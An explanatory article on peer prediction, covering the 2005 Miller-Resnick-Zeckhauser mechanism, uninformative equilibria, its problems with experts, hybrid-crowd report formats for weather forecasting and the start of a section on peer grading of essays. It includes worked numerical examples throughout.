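# Eliciting truthful judgements from experts and non-experts with peer prediction

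## How peer prediction pays for honest reports when there is no answer key

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. The organiser pays each person according to the statistical relation between their report and other people's reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They had product reviews, refereeing and grant panels in mind, and they built on economic theory from the late 1970s and 1980s about how to draw out private information when different people's information is correlated. The reports can also come from AI systems.

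A correct answer, or ground truth, can be unavailable for several reasons. There may be no objective fact, as with the quality of a restaurant meal. The fact may be private, as when only an appliance's owners know how often it breaks down. Or the fact may become known too late to base payments on it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a current example, tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can look up which of two proposals is better, so the test uses the preferences of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. At first, researchers who rated the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements they called strongly confident. The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals, on which Baig and colleagues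 put human agreement at 77%. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%.

In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work. The researchers also sometimes rated proposals outside their own field. Baig and colleagues paid them professional rates for their time, so nobody earned more by giving one answer than another. Paying for careful judgement is harder, because flat pay doesn't reward close reading and a bonus for matching colleagues encourages researchers to guess what their colleagues will say.

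### Signals, beliefs and proper scores

In a simplified review panel, each reviewer reads a proposal and forms a private impression, "good" or "bad", called the reviewer's *signal*. Suppose that five proposals in six are sound, that each reviewer has a 0.8 probability of finding a sound proposal good, and that every reviewer finds an unsound one bad. The *signal distribution* gives the probability of each signal given the truth. Reviewers have a *common prior* if they all start with the same probabilities over truths and signals.

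A reviewer can use these numbers to work out how likely a colleague is to have seen "good". A reviewer who saw "good" knows that the proposal is sound, so the probability is 0.8. For a reviewer who saw "bad", it is equally likely that the proposal is sound but looked bad (5/6 × 1/5 = 1/6) and that it is unsound (also 1/6), so the probability is half of 0.8, or 0.4.

The gap between 0.8 and 0.4 makes payment possible. Miller and colleagues call the underlying condition *stochastic relevance*, meaning that different signals must lead to different beliefs about what the peer saw. They show that when all raters draw their signals from the same distribution and different kinds of product produce different signals, the condition fails only by coincidence. Where it fails, the payments give raters no reason to be honest. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on economic theory done with the help of language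 models, discusses a rejected scheme for eliciting honest grades and points out that if the quantity used for scoring is independent of a grader's own signal, a constant report does at least as well as an honest one.

The other ingredient is a *proper scoring rule*, a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states the true belief. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability 0.8 and earns 1 minus the size of the error. Her best forecast is then 1, since that is right four times in five. Squaring the error removes the temptation. If her true belief is *p* and her stated forecast is *q*, the expected value of 1 minus the squared error is

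$$1 - p(1-p) - (p-q)^2.$$

She cannot change the term *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The last term penalizes her for misstating her belief, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

### The 2005 mechanism

A proper scoring rule normally needs an event that everyone can observe, such as whether it rains tomorrow. Miller and colleagues replace that event with another rater's report. Their mechanism works as follows on the review panel.

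1. Each reviewer privately reports "good" or "bad".
2. For each reviewer, the designer picks another reviewer as the peer.
3. The designer converts the first reviewer's report into a forecast that the peer will say "good": 0.8 after a report of "good", 0.4 after a report of "bad".
4. The designer scores that forecast against what the peer actually reported, paying 1 minus the squared error.

The reviewer never states a probability. The designer does the Bayesian arithmetic on her behalf, and her only decision is which of two forecasts to stand behind. If the peer is honest, her expected scores are these:

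| What the reviewer saw | Chance that the peer says "good" | Expected score for reporting "good" | Expected score for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| bad | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

In both rows, an honest report earns 0.16 more than a lie, which is the squared distance between the two forecasts. The panel therefore has a *truthful equilibrium*, meaning that honesty is each reporter's best choice if the others are honest. The equilibrium is called strict because lying earns less after either signal.

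Paying for agreement alone would not ensure honest reports. In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and a buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect the next buyer to have a good one, with probability 0.54, so if she were paid only for agreement, she would hide her bad experience. The mechanism instead scores the forecast of the next buyer's report that her own report implies. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, an honest report earns her −0.69 on average and a false "good" earns −0.75, so she does better by being honest even though she expects the next buyer to disagree.

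Multiplying every payment by the same positive number does not change these comparisons, so the designer can scale payments up to compensate reviewers for effort. On the review panel, a reviewer who does not open the proposal believes that an honest peer will say "good" with probability 2/3. Her best blind report is "good", which has an expected score of 0.76. If she reads the proposal and reports honestly, her expected score is 0.84 with probability 2/3 and 0.76 with probability 1/3, an average of about 0.81. The difference is a little over 0.05, so if reading costs her 10 dollars' worth of time, the designer must pay at least 188 dollars per point of score to make up for it. The designer can then reduce the total bill by subtracting a constant from every payment. This does not change the incentives, as long as reviewers still agree to take part.

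### Information and garbling

Later theorists found a more general way to describe why lying costs money. *Mutual information* measures how much one random quantity tells about another. For two signals *X* and *Y*, in bits, it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are independent. For two reviewers on the panel it is about 0.11 bits, which is small because one reviewer's impression is only weak evidence of another's.

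Now suppose one reviewer softens her reports by tossing a coin whenever she sees "bad" and reporting "good" on heads. The mutual information between her reports and her colleague's signal drops to about 0.04 bits. Garbling of this kind can't raise the mutual information, because her report depends only on her signal and a coin that has no connection with the colleague. The report therefore carries no information about the colleague's signal that her own signal didn't already carry. Always swapping "good" and "bad" leaves the mutual information unchanged, because relabelling destroys no information.

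Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, made this the basis of a general recipe. The designer pays each person a measure of the mutual information between her report and a peer's, so garbling her report can only lower her pay. They also showed that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an unbiased estimate of mutual information, which brings the 2005 mechanism into the same framework. That connection depends on honest reporting, because the designer in the 2005 mechanism takes the forecasts 0.8 and 0.4 from the assumed prior, and they don't change when reporters stop behaving as the prior supposes.

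### When everyone says the same thing

Suppose that all the reviewers say "good" about every proposal. Each report becomes a forecast of 0.8 that a peer will say "good", and every peer does, so each reviewer earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, compared with an average of about 0.81 for honest reporting. A reviewer who says "bad" instead gets a forecast of 0.4 and earns only 0.64, so no reviewer gains by switching. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which reporters do best by all giving the same answer whatever they observed. Unanimous "bad" is another, and it also pays more than honesty, at 0.84. In both cases, reviewers don't have to open a proposal, and their reports carry zero bits of information about one another.

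According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016), the major problem with the original method is that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium. The problem also appeared in a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, played a simplified peer-prediction game that displayed the potential earnings. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that the players soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, while a control group on flat pay reported more honestly.

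The conditions of that experiment were unfavourable to the mechanism in some respects. The task took almost no effort, and flat pay does best on such tasks. Kong and colleagues also note that the experimenters told the players the payoffs but not that honesty was an equilibrium. A real survey organiser would have good reason to mention it. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a 2014 study in which uninformed equilibria did not seem to cause problems. The bad equilibria are therefore a demonstrated risk, but how often people reach them probably depends on how clearly they can see the payoffs and how much effort honesty takes.

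Miller and colleagues foresaw collusion and proposed some defences. The designer can pick the peer at random after the reports are in, or call in an outside expert when the pattern of ratings looks suspicious. Random selection helps against two friends with a private arrangement, but not when the whole panel says "good", because every possible peer then gives the same answer. Miller and colleagues also described a balanced-budget version in which each rater in effect funds another's payment, so the raters as a group cannot gain money by colluding. They can still avoid the work of reading by all saying "good".

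Other designers changed the payments. In 2009, Jurca and Faltings removed the simplest uninformative equilibria by scoring each report against three peers. For questions with two possible signals, Kong and colleagues chose the scoring rule and modified the mechanism so that honest reporting pays strictly more than every other equilibrium. Their version still requires the designer to know the prior and, like the original, treats reporters as interchangeable. A separate problem is that reporters can agree on an easily observed feature, such as the length of an essay.

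### The expert who sees what others miss

The panel's numbers also show a fault unrelated to collusion. An experienced reviewer notices that a proposal's central measurement cannot work, for a reason that takes years in the field to recognise. Her peer is a non-expert, and the proposal will look to him like any sound one, so she expects him to say "good" with probability 0.8.

If she reports "bad", the designer enters a forecast of 0.4 on her behalf and she earns 0.68 on average. If she reports "good", the forecast is 0.8 and she earns 0.84 on average. Honesty therefore earns her 0.16 less on average, even though everyone else on the panel is honest and she is the only one who knows the proposal is bad.

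The scoring rule still rewards the forecast closest to her true belief, but step 3 converts her report into the wrong forecast. It uses 0.4, which is what an ordinary reviewer believes after an ordinary bad impression, and the expert believes something else. With the squared-error score, the dividing line is the midpoint between the two forecasts, 0.6. Any reviewer who puts the chance of a "good" from the peer above that gains by saying "good", whatever she saw. The dissatisfied buyer in Miller and colleagues' example did not lose by being honest because the designer had calculated her belief correctly, but a dissenter does lose when the designer's model omits her reasons for dissent.

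Whether an expert gains from honesty therefore depends on who else is on the panel. If other experts would spot and report the same flaw, she can expect to earn more by reporting it too once more than a quarter of her possible peers are experts, because the chance that her peer reports "good" then falls below 0.6. With fewer experts, each can expect to earn more by not reporting the flaw, and the panel loses the judgements it recruited them for.

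A better-informed designer could not always fix this. If none of the other reviewers can detect the flaw, the expert expects 0.8 from her peer whether or not she has found it, and stochastic relevance fails. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove that no mechanism can then make honesty strictly better than lying, even if the designer knows every probability. Something in the other reports has to vary with what the expert saw, and reports from one more expert may be enough.

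### Three meanings of expertise

"Better informed" can mean at least three things, and each causes different difficulties for a designer. Miller and colleagues touched on all of them but did not present them as a theory of expertise.

An expert may have finer signals than a non-expert, distinguishing several grades of good and bad rather than only good or bad. Miller and colleagues studied the related problem of fitting detailed impressions into a few categories, such as one to five stars. They assumed that products come in only two kinds and that a higher signal is always stronger evidence for the good kind. Under these assumptions, squared-error scoring can make it best for raters to choose the category that contains their true impression. The designer must set the category boundaries at equal steps in the rater's probability that the product is good, which generally means unequal steps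 in the impression. Miller and colleagues left open whether honest coarse reports are possible in more complicated settings.

An expert may instead have *more accurate* signals, meaning the same kind of impression as everyone else but with less noise. The researchers who misread a proposal in Baig and colleagues' study had less accurate signals in this sense. Miller and colleagues treat quality as a number that each rater observes with random error, and let raters report both their observation and how precise it is. The designer can then compute the right forecast for each rater. Greater precision raises the expected score, so better raters earn more without any special treatment. In the balanced-budget version, however, a rater who knows that her signals are less precise than other people's can expect to lose money by taking part, so the designer may need deposits or a threat of exclusion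 to keep her in.

The hardest case is *additional* signals, where an expert observes something that others do not. The hidden flaw is one example, and the earlier work that some of the safety researchers had not come across is another. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who also knows some computer science. She has her own opinion of a proposal and an idea of how the computer scientists will receive it. If she is asked only for her opinion, she will sometimes shift it towards the one she expects from them. Miller and colleagues compare her to the "Yes Man" in a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, a subordinate who has his own view and a hint of the boss's. No scoring rule can elicit his own view without the hint mixed in. To fix this, they propose asking more questions, such as a separate rating from the standpoint of each discipline, until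 nothing the rater leaves unreported would help to predict the peer's report.

### What the designer had to know

The designer of the 2005 mechanism needs the probability of each possible truth and the signal distribution to turn reports into forecasts. The raters have to start from the same figures, or at least trust the designer's. If raters differ systematically, for example in how harsh they are, the designer needs a signal distribution for each type of rater, and must know either each rater's type or how common each type is.

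Miller and colleagues proposed to estimate all this from past ratings. A website could sort products into classes by their share of favourable reports and use the number in each class as its prior. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), argued that this plan is circular, because the estimates are right only if people already reported honestly without the mechanism, in which case it isn't needed. An organiser might get around this by paying for a small, carefully supervised sample and estimating from that. The objection has more force for expert panels. Baig and colleagues' exercise, for example, had ten researchers and 135 proposals, which is little data for estimating how each kind of researcher reacts to each kind of flaw.

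The designer can also ask the raters for the missing information. Miller and colleagues suggested that raters with unusual beliefs could report those too, preferably before they see the product, so that the experience does not influence their answers. Theorists call a mechanism *detail-free* if the designer can run it without knowing the signal distributions, and *minimal* if it asks people only for their signals. Radanovic and Faltings (2017), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, describe a trade-off between the two, in which the designer must either know more about the reporters or ask them for more than their signals. They cite their own earlier proof that this trade-off is unavoidable when each person answers a single question, because no minimal mechanism can then ensure honest reports for every common prior that the reporters might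 hold.

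## Weather forecasting: separate report formats for experts and non-experts

The 2005 mechanism gives every reporter the same list of answers. Han, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds*, let people choose between report formats of different precision. In their example, a weather centre asks a mixed crowd whether tomorrow will be sunny or rainy. Some people have a precise estimate of the chance of sun, and others have only a rough impression, such as "probably sunny". The centre can't tell these people apart and doesn't know the size of each group. Han and colleagues design payments so that each person does best by choosing the format that fits what they know and filling it in honestly, provided that everyone else does the same.

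Tomorrow's weather is known within a day, so a centre that could wait that long would not need peer prediction. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, point out that an ordinary proper scoring rule works whenever payment can wait for the outcome. Their example is whether a start-up will succeed, which may take years to settle. Weather still suits the theory because there is a single truth with two possible values and everybody's signal is evidence about it.

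*Truthful Information Elicitation without Verification from Hybrid Crowd*, an earlier presentation of the work by Ruan, Han and colleagues, describes how a single format, though simpler, can fail. If everyone picks from a short list, the experts' detail is lost because a forecaster who puts the chance of sun at 0.6 and one who puts it at 0.9 both choose "sunny". If everyone has to state a probability, non-experts may lack the background knowledge to do so. Someone with a vague impression that it will be sunny might write 0.6 or 0.95, and a centre that takes the number at face value will give that impression too little weight or too much.

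Other designers have allowed for differences between reporters without giving them different report formats. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, for example, Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020) sort users into clusters, but all users choose from the same set of answers.

### What makes someone an expert

In Han and colleagues' model, an expert's signal is a point on a continuous scale. There are one or more groups of non-experts, each with its own short list of possible signals. In the worked example, the experts' scale runs from −100 to 100. One group of non-experts distinguishes four levels, from "very likely rainy" to "very likely sunny", and another distinguishes only "rainy" and "sunny".

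"Expert" here means someone with finer signals, who need not be more accurate. In the worked example, an expert who had to say just "sun" or "rain" would be right about 72% of the time, compared with 70% for the non-experts in both groups. The expert's advantage is that she can tell strong evidence from weak. Her probability of sun can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, depending on her signal, while a member of the two-level group always has a probability of 0.3 or 0.7. The theory would even allow experts who are less accurate on average than the non-experts, as long as some of the experts' signals are strong enough.

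A centre that uses these mechanisms therefore learns how precisely each person can express a belief, but not whose beliefs are more often right. Even a person with a reliable rule of thumb counts as a non-expert if the rule is crude.

### What the designer and the crowd must share

The main assumption behind the proofs is that people's signals are independent of one another given the truth. If it is going to be sunny, for example, one person's impression carries no further information about another's. The designer can therefore work out what a person expects of any peer from that person's probability of sun alone. The assumption fails if two people read the same newspaper forecast, because they will then make the same mistakes. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest pairing each person with somebody whose information comes from a different source, which is easier if the organiser knows something about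 the participants. Han and colleagues pick peers at random, so they need independence across the whole crowd.

The designer must also know the prior probability of sun and the signal distribution of each group, and the participants must share this knowledge. The designer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group or how large the groups are, because the choice of report format replaces that information. This is an advantage over the version of the 2005 mechanism for systematically different raters, which requires each rater's type or the frequency of the types.

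Different signals must also lead to different expectations about what peers saw. This extends the stochastic relevance condition to several kinds of peer. For experts, it implies that each point on their scale corresponds to a different probability of sun.

Finally, for every signal that a non-expert can receive, there must be an expert signal that leads to the same probability of sun. If "probably sunny" means 0.7 for a non-expert, some possible expert signal must also mean 0.7. Han and colleagues describe this condition as technical but mild. Only one of their two mechanisms uses the condition, which gives the designer a point at which to compare the two formats.

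### Paying for a probability

Both mechanisms build on a payment rule that Kong and Schoenebeck call the common ground mechanism. Two people each state a probability of sun, *p* and *q*. If the prior probability of sun is *P*, both receive

$$\ln\left(\frac{pq}{P}+\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{1-P}\right).$$

With a prior of 0.5, this simplifies to ln(2(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))). Two people who both say 0.9 earn about 0.49 each. If one says 0.9 and the other 0.1, they each lose about 1.02. Anyone who repeats the prior earns zero, whatever the other person says.

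The formula works as a logarithmic scoring rule, although it resembles a reward for agreement. The quantity inside the logarithm is the factor by which one person's stated probability should change the probability of the other person's actual signal. Multiplying this factor by the signal's usual frequency gives a forecast of that signal, so each person is in effect forecasting the other's signal. The forecast is accurate when the stated probability is honest. When both people report honestly, the expected payment equals the mutual information between their signals, calculated with natural logarithms.

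To use the rule, the designer needs to know only the prior probability of sun, not the signal distribution, because people state probabilities themselves.

The rule doesn't remove the bad equilibria, however. Two people who agree to declare that sun is certain each earn ln 2, or about 0.69, and neither gains by backing out. If experts' honest probabilities took every value between 0 and 1 equally often, two honest experts would earn only about 0.06 each on average. Kong and Schoenebeck show that no mechanism can make honesty the best-paid outcome on a single question, because people can always pretend to know the answer. They do make it the best-paid outcome, apart from consistent relabelling of the answers, when each pair handles at least two similar questions in random order. Han and colleagues work with a single question, and their theorems show that honesty is an equilibrium, but not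 that it is the best-paid one.

### The composite mechanism

The composite mechanism's payment rule depends on the format a person chooses. A person who chooses the experts' format receives the common ground payment, computed with a random peer who chose the same format. A person who chooses a non-expert format receives the 2005 payment, also computed with a peer who chose the same format, minus the score of a forecast that uses only the usual frequencies.

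Each rule makes people honest within its own format, but people also choose the format, and they will choose the one that pays better. Suppose again that the prior is 0.5 and that experts' honest probabilities take every value between 0 and 1 equally often. Non-experts see "sunny" or "rainy" and are right 70% of the time. A non-expert who sees "sunny" believes the probability of sun is 0.7 and expects a payment of 0.013 for an honest answer. If she poses as an expert and states 0.7, she expects 0.027. The designer could try to keep her in the non-expert format by multiplying its payments by five, but then an expert whose probability is 0.9 would expect 0.193 for ticking "sunny" and only 0.115 for an honest forecast.

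Han and colleagues solve the problem by multiplying the payments for each coarse answer by one constant and adding another. A graph with a person's probability of sun on the horizontal axis and their expected payment on the vertical axis shows which constants work.

An expert who reports honestly has an expected payment of zero when their probability equals the prior. The expected payment rises ever more steeply as their probability moves away from the prior in either direction, because a probability further from the prior implies a sharper forecast of the peer's report.

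A person's expected payment for ticking "sunny" is a straight line on the same graph. It depends on the chance that a non-expert peer also says "sunny", which is 0.3 + 0.4*p* for someone whose probability of sun is *p*. Multiplying the payments by a constant changes the line's slope, and adding a constant moves the line up or down.

Experts must not gain by ticking "sunny", so the line can't rise above the curve anywhere. A non-expert at 0.7 must also not gain by posing as an expert. If she did pose as one, she would do best to state 0.7, which would earn her the height of the curve at 0.7, so the line can't be below the curve there. The line must therefore meet the curve at 0.7 and stay on or below it everywhere else. Only the tangent at 0.7 does this, so each informative answer has exactly one correct pair of constants. This step relies on the assumption about matching signals, because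 the argument only works if an expert could be at exactly 0.7.

In the example, the curve has a height of 0.027 and a slope of 0.276 at 0.7. The original payments for "sunny" give a line with a slope of 0.129, so the designer multiplies them by about 2.14 and subtracts 0.0004. The non-expert now expects 0.027 for an honest "sunny". An expert at 0.9 expects 0.082 for ticking "sunny", less than the 0.115 she expects for her honest forecast. If an answer carries no information about the weather, the multiplier and the amount subtracted are both zero, and the answer pays nothing.

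The same picture shows why the other possible lies don't help. Every coarse answer, from every group, has its own tangent, which touches the curve at the probability the answer implies. A curve of this shape lies above all its tangents, so a person whose honest answer implies 0.7 expects less from any answer that implies a different probability. Han and colleagues prove separately that people don't gain by lying within their own format and that they don't gain by switching to another, but both results follow from this geometry.

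The tangents also determine expected pay, which depends on a person's probability and not on the report format. An expert and a non-expert whose probability is 0.7 therefore expect the same amount. In the example, expected pay averages 0.06 for experts and 0.027 for non-experts because some of the experts' probabilities are much further from 0.5.

The designer needs both the experts' and the non-experts' signal distributions to calculate the constants. The height and slope of the curve depend on how often expert peers hold each probability. Han and colleagues give explicit formulas, and the designer can compute the constants before anyone reports.

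### The mutual-information mechanism

Han and colleagues' other mechanism doesn't need these constants, because it sets everyone the same task. The steps are as follows.

1. Each person chooses a format and reports in it.
2. For each person, the designer picks one random peer from the experts' format and one from every non-expert format.
3. The designer converts the person's report into a forecast of each peer's report.
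4. The designer scores each forecast with a proper scoring rule, subtracts the score of a forecast based on the usual frequencies, and adds up the results.

A non-expert who ticks "sunny" is thus predicting an expert as well as other non-experts. Her format affects only how she expresses her belief, not which kinds of peer she has to predict, so she cannot earn more by switching formats.

The designer can give some comparisons more weight than others, but the weights on a person's comparisons must stay the same if that person switches formats, even though the switch changes the sizes of two groups. Equal weights satisfy this condition, as do weights that depend only on the total number of people. Each format must also have at least three users, so that two remain if one leaves.

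With the logarithmic rule, the payment for each comparison is given by the earlier common ground formula, but *p* or *q* may now come from a coarse answer. With a prior of 0.5 and non-experts who are right 70% of the time, "sunny" counts as 0.7 and "rainy" as 0.3. The experts' probabilities are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives expected payments for a non-expert who saw "sunny" and for an expert whose probability is 0.9.

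| Person and report | Against a non-expert peer | Against an expert peer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert at 0.7, honest "sunny" | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| Non-expert at 0.7, posing as an expert at 0.9 | −0.001 | −0.011 | −0.012 |
| Expert at 0.9, honest forecast | 0.052 | 0.115 | 0.167 |
| Expert at 0.9, ticking "sunny" | 0.039 | 0.082 | 0.121 |

The first column of payments is easy to check. A non-expert at 0.7 expects her peer to say "sunny" with probability 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If she reports honestly, she earns ln 1.16 when the peer says "sunny" and ln 0.84 when the peer says "rainy", which averages 0.013. If she claims 0.9, the designer enters a forecast of 0.66 on her behalf. She then earns more when the peer agrees (ln 1.32) but loses more when the peer disagrees (ln 0.68), and the average falls just below zero. An expert at 0.9 does expect the peer to say "sunny"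 with probability 0.66. If she ticked "sunny" instead, she would understate what she knows, and her expected payment would fall from 0.052 to 0.039.

Han and colleagues' proof rests on showing that honesty is best in each column separately. An honest report produces the correct forecast of every kind of peer, and a proper scoring rule gives the correct forecast the highest expected score. Honest reports therefore also maximize the sum across columns. The proof doesn't require an expert whose probability matches a non-expert's, so the mutual-information mechanism works without the matching assumption.

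It also needs less information in practice, at least with the logarithmic rule, because the payment formula contains only the prior and the probabilities that the reports imply. If experts state their probabilities directly, the designer needs one number for each coarse answer, such as 0.7 for "sunny", rather than the full distribution of the experts' signals. The guarantee still depends on those numbers being right, since the formula treats "sunny" as 0.7 even if it means 0.6.

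### The forecaster who sees a front that others miss

Separate report formats partly fix the flaw that made the 2005 mechanism punish experts. An expert with unusually strong evidence can now report a probability of 0.9 or 0.05, and the designer uses that belief instead of an ordinary reporter's.

The designer still infers what a forecaster expects of her peers from the single number she reports. This becomes a problem when she has additional information that also tells her what others will get wrong. Suppose she has noticed an approaching front that amateurs usually miss. She puts the chance of sun at 0.05, but because the sky looks clear, she expects 80% of the non-experts to say "sunny". Her signal helps predict theirs even when the true weather is known, which violates the assumption that signals are independent given the truth.

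In the example, the composite mechanism would pay her 0.150 on average for an honest forecast if the other experts' forecasts follow their usual pattern for a rainy or sunny day. She would average 0.179 if she instead used the non-experts' format and ticked "sunny". Honesty becomes the better choice if she can count on other experts having seen the front too, because two forecasts of 0.05 earn about 0.59 each. The mutual-information mechanism also compares her with a non-expert, so she would lose about 0.15 on average by being honest and only about 0.07 by ticking "sunny".

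Both mechanisms therefore suit experts who have a more detailed version of the evidence everyone has, but they offer no guarantee to experts whose evidence differs in kind from the crowd's.

### Honest beliefs and honest formats

Han and colleagues prove that both mechanisms are *strictly posterior truthful*. A person's posterior is their probability of sun after seeing their signal. The property means that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that a person who deviates from it to a report implying a different posterior earns strictly less in expectation.

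Strict truthfulness would require every false report to earn less in expectation than an honest one. The mechanisms don't meet this standard because some false reports imply the right probability. For example, a non-expert who saw "sunny" can report 0.7 in the experts' format and expect the same payment as for honestly reporting "sunny".

The tie does not affect the weather prediction when signals are independent given the truth, because the centre then needs only each person's probability to combine the reports. With a prior of 0.5, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 combine to about 0.95, whether the 0.7 came from an expert's report or a non-expert's tick. Han and colleagues use this argument to defend their definition.

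Han and colleagues also say that the centre learns its reporters' expertise, and the tie matters here. A centre that wants to know whom to consult next time would infer expertise from the choice of format, but the payments don't stop a non-expert from choosing the experts' format and stating 0.7. To do so, she would have to work out that her impression corresponds to a probability of 0.7, which takes more effort than ticking a box. If people avoid needless effort, most will probably report honestly when the payments tie, but the model doesn't include effort. They name a strictly truthful mechanism for mixed crowds as perhaps the most important open question.

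The model also assumes that each format matches its users' signals exactly, but people's real impressions may be finer than the options they can report. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo and Kash, 2025) shows that this mismatch eliminates most equilibria of several well-known mechanisms with two possible reports.

### Simulated crowds

Han and colleagues used simulations to measure how much a choice of formats improves the final prediction. They simulated a crowd with experts and two groups of non-experts, combined the reports, and predicted whichever weather had the higher resulting probability. They ran each setting 10,000 times and measured how often this prediction was right.

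The comparison covered five mechanisms. The composite and mutual-information mechanisms receive the same honest reports, so their results are identical. Each of the other three required everyone to use the same format, which was either the experts', the first non-expert group's or the second non-expert group's.

The simulated people always answered as honestly as the format allowed, and Han and colleagues chose how they would answer when the format didn't fit their information. Experts converted their signals to the matching coarse answer. Non-experts in the coarser group who had to use the finer group's list picked at random among the answers consistent with their impression. Non-experts who had to state a probability picked a random number from a range. With two possible impressions, "rainy" became a number between 0 and 0.5 and "sunny" one between 0.5 and 1.

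| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| High variance (noisier expert signals) | All mechanisms approached perfect accuracy, with the two mixed-format mechanisms the most accurate |
| Standard (expert signals with a variance of 1) | The single-format mechanisms approached perfect accuracy more slowly than the mixed-format ones |
| Standard, but with a prior of 0.8 for one outcome | Accuracy never approached 100% when everyone had to state a probability |

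The failure in the last setting probably follows from the assumption about how non-experts invent probabilities. Suppose the prior probability of sun is 0.8. A non-expert who sees "sunny" states a random number between 0.5 and 1. A typical one is 0.75, which is below the prior, so the centre reads it as slight evidence of rain. A "rainy" impression becomes a number around 0.25, which the centre reads as very strong evidence of rain. Even a crowd with mostly sunny impressions can therefore convince the centre that it will rain, and adding more people makes the error more certain.

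Real people may not ignore the prior as completely as the simulated people do. A non-expert who lives in a sunny place and has a sunny impression might well say 0.9. Still, the simulation shows that a format can do serious damage if it requires knowledge its users lack. It doesn't test incentives, because the simulated people never tried to earn more by misreporting.

### The election poll

Han and colleagues also asked 707 Mechanical Turk workers which report format suited them. The survey ran on 1 and 2 November 2020, just before the US presidential election. Each participant predicted the winner, chose one of several ranges for Donald Trump's electoral votes, and gave an exact number. They then said which of the three answers was closest to their best estimate.

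Of the participants, 41.7% preferred to report a range, 33.1% preferred just to pick the winner, and 25.2% preferred to report an exact number. This supports the premise that people in a crowd differ in their knowledge, or at least in how they see it.

Han and colleagues compared the groups using everyone's exact number, including the guesses of people who preferred a coarser format. They calculated each group's mean squared error, the average squared distance between prediction and truth, for every result that was still possible. The people who preferred exact answers had the lowest error for any result below 310 electoral votes for Trump, who received 232. The people who preferred to name only a winner did worse than both other groups, and the difference was statistically significant. The majority in each group predicted the same winner.

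These results give some support to letting people sort themselves, but the way participants were excluded favours the exact-answer group. Some participants gave an exact number that contradicted their own range. Han and colleagues removed them only if they had named the exact number as their best estimate, reasoning that the others were just guessing. This left 660 participants. The filter removed careless respondents from the exact-answer group but not from the others, so it would have widened the gap between the groups even if they were equally knowledgeable.

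The exact-answer group's mean squared error was lowest for a hypothetical result of 258 votes. Mean squared error is always lowest at a group's own average, so the group predicted 258 votes on average, which was 26 too high. Although the group had an advantage on the exact question, its members shared a sizeable error that comparing their predictions with each other would not have revealed.

The poll also asked about Senate elections and the spread of Covid-19. For the number of new US cases on 30 November, Han and colleagues compared the groups again using only the ranges, with the middle of each range as the prediction. The people who preferred exact answers did worse than those who preferred ranges for most possible results. Han and colleagues suggest this was because the ranges discarded detail from the exact answers. Another possible explanation is that preferring exact answers is only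 weakly related to accuracy.

Every participant received $0.30 whatever they answered, so nobody could gain by claiming to be an expert, and the poll did not test incentives. Under either mechanism, the choice of format would affect a person's pay. People who overrate their own expertise would choose the experts' format in good faith and state probabilities that are too extreme. The theory excludes such people by assuming that everyone knows exactly how informative their own signal is.

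Han and colleagues called for experiments on how people behave strategically under these payments, but none seems to have followed. The 2021 version of the paper appears to be the latest, and Han's website lists it under ongoing work.

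## Essay grading: when graders can agree on superficial features

The people in the weather example already had their information, so the payments only had to keep them honest, but graders have to put in effort to get theirs. In large courses, students often grade one another's essays because the staff cannot read them all. A student can read an essay closely, or look only at its length, layout and grammar and guess its quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that peer prediction can pay students more for looking at these superficial features than for reading closely.

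Graders can check an essay's length, layout and grammar with little effort, and they mostly agree on them. Judging the argument takes longer, and careful readers disagree about it more often. If graders are paid according to how well their reports match, they can therefore earn more by reporting on superficial features than by judging the argument.

### How cheap signals change the pay

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) contains an example that can be used to quantify this objection. In it, half of all essays are good. Good essays are well written 80% of the time, and bad essays are badly written 80% of the time. Length has nothing to do with quality. A close reader forms the right impression of an essay's quality 70% of the time. Impressions of the writing are right 90% of the time, and anyone can see whether an essay is long.

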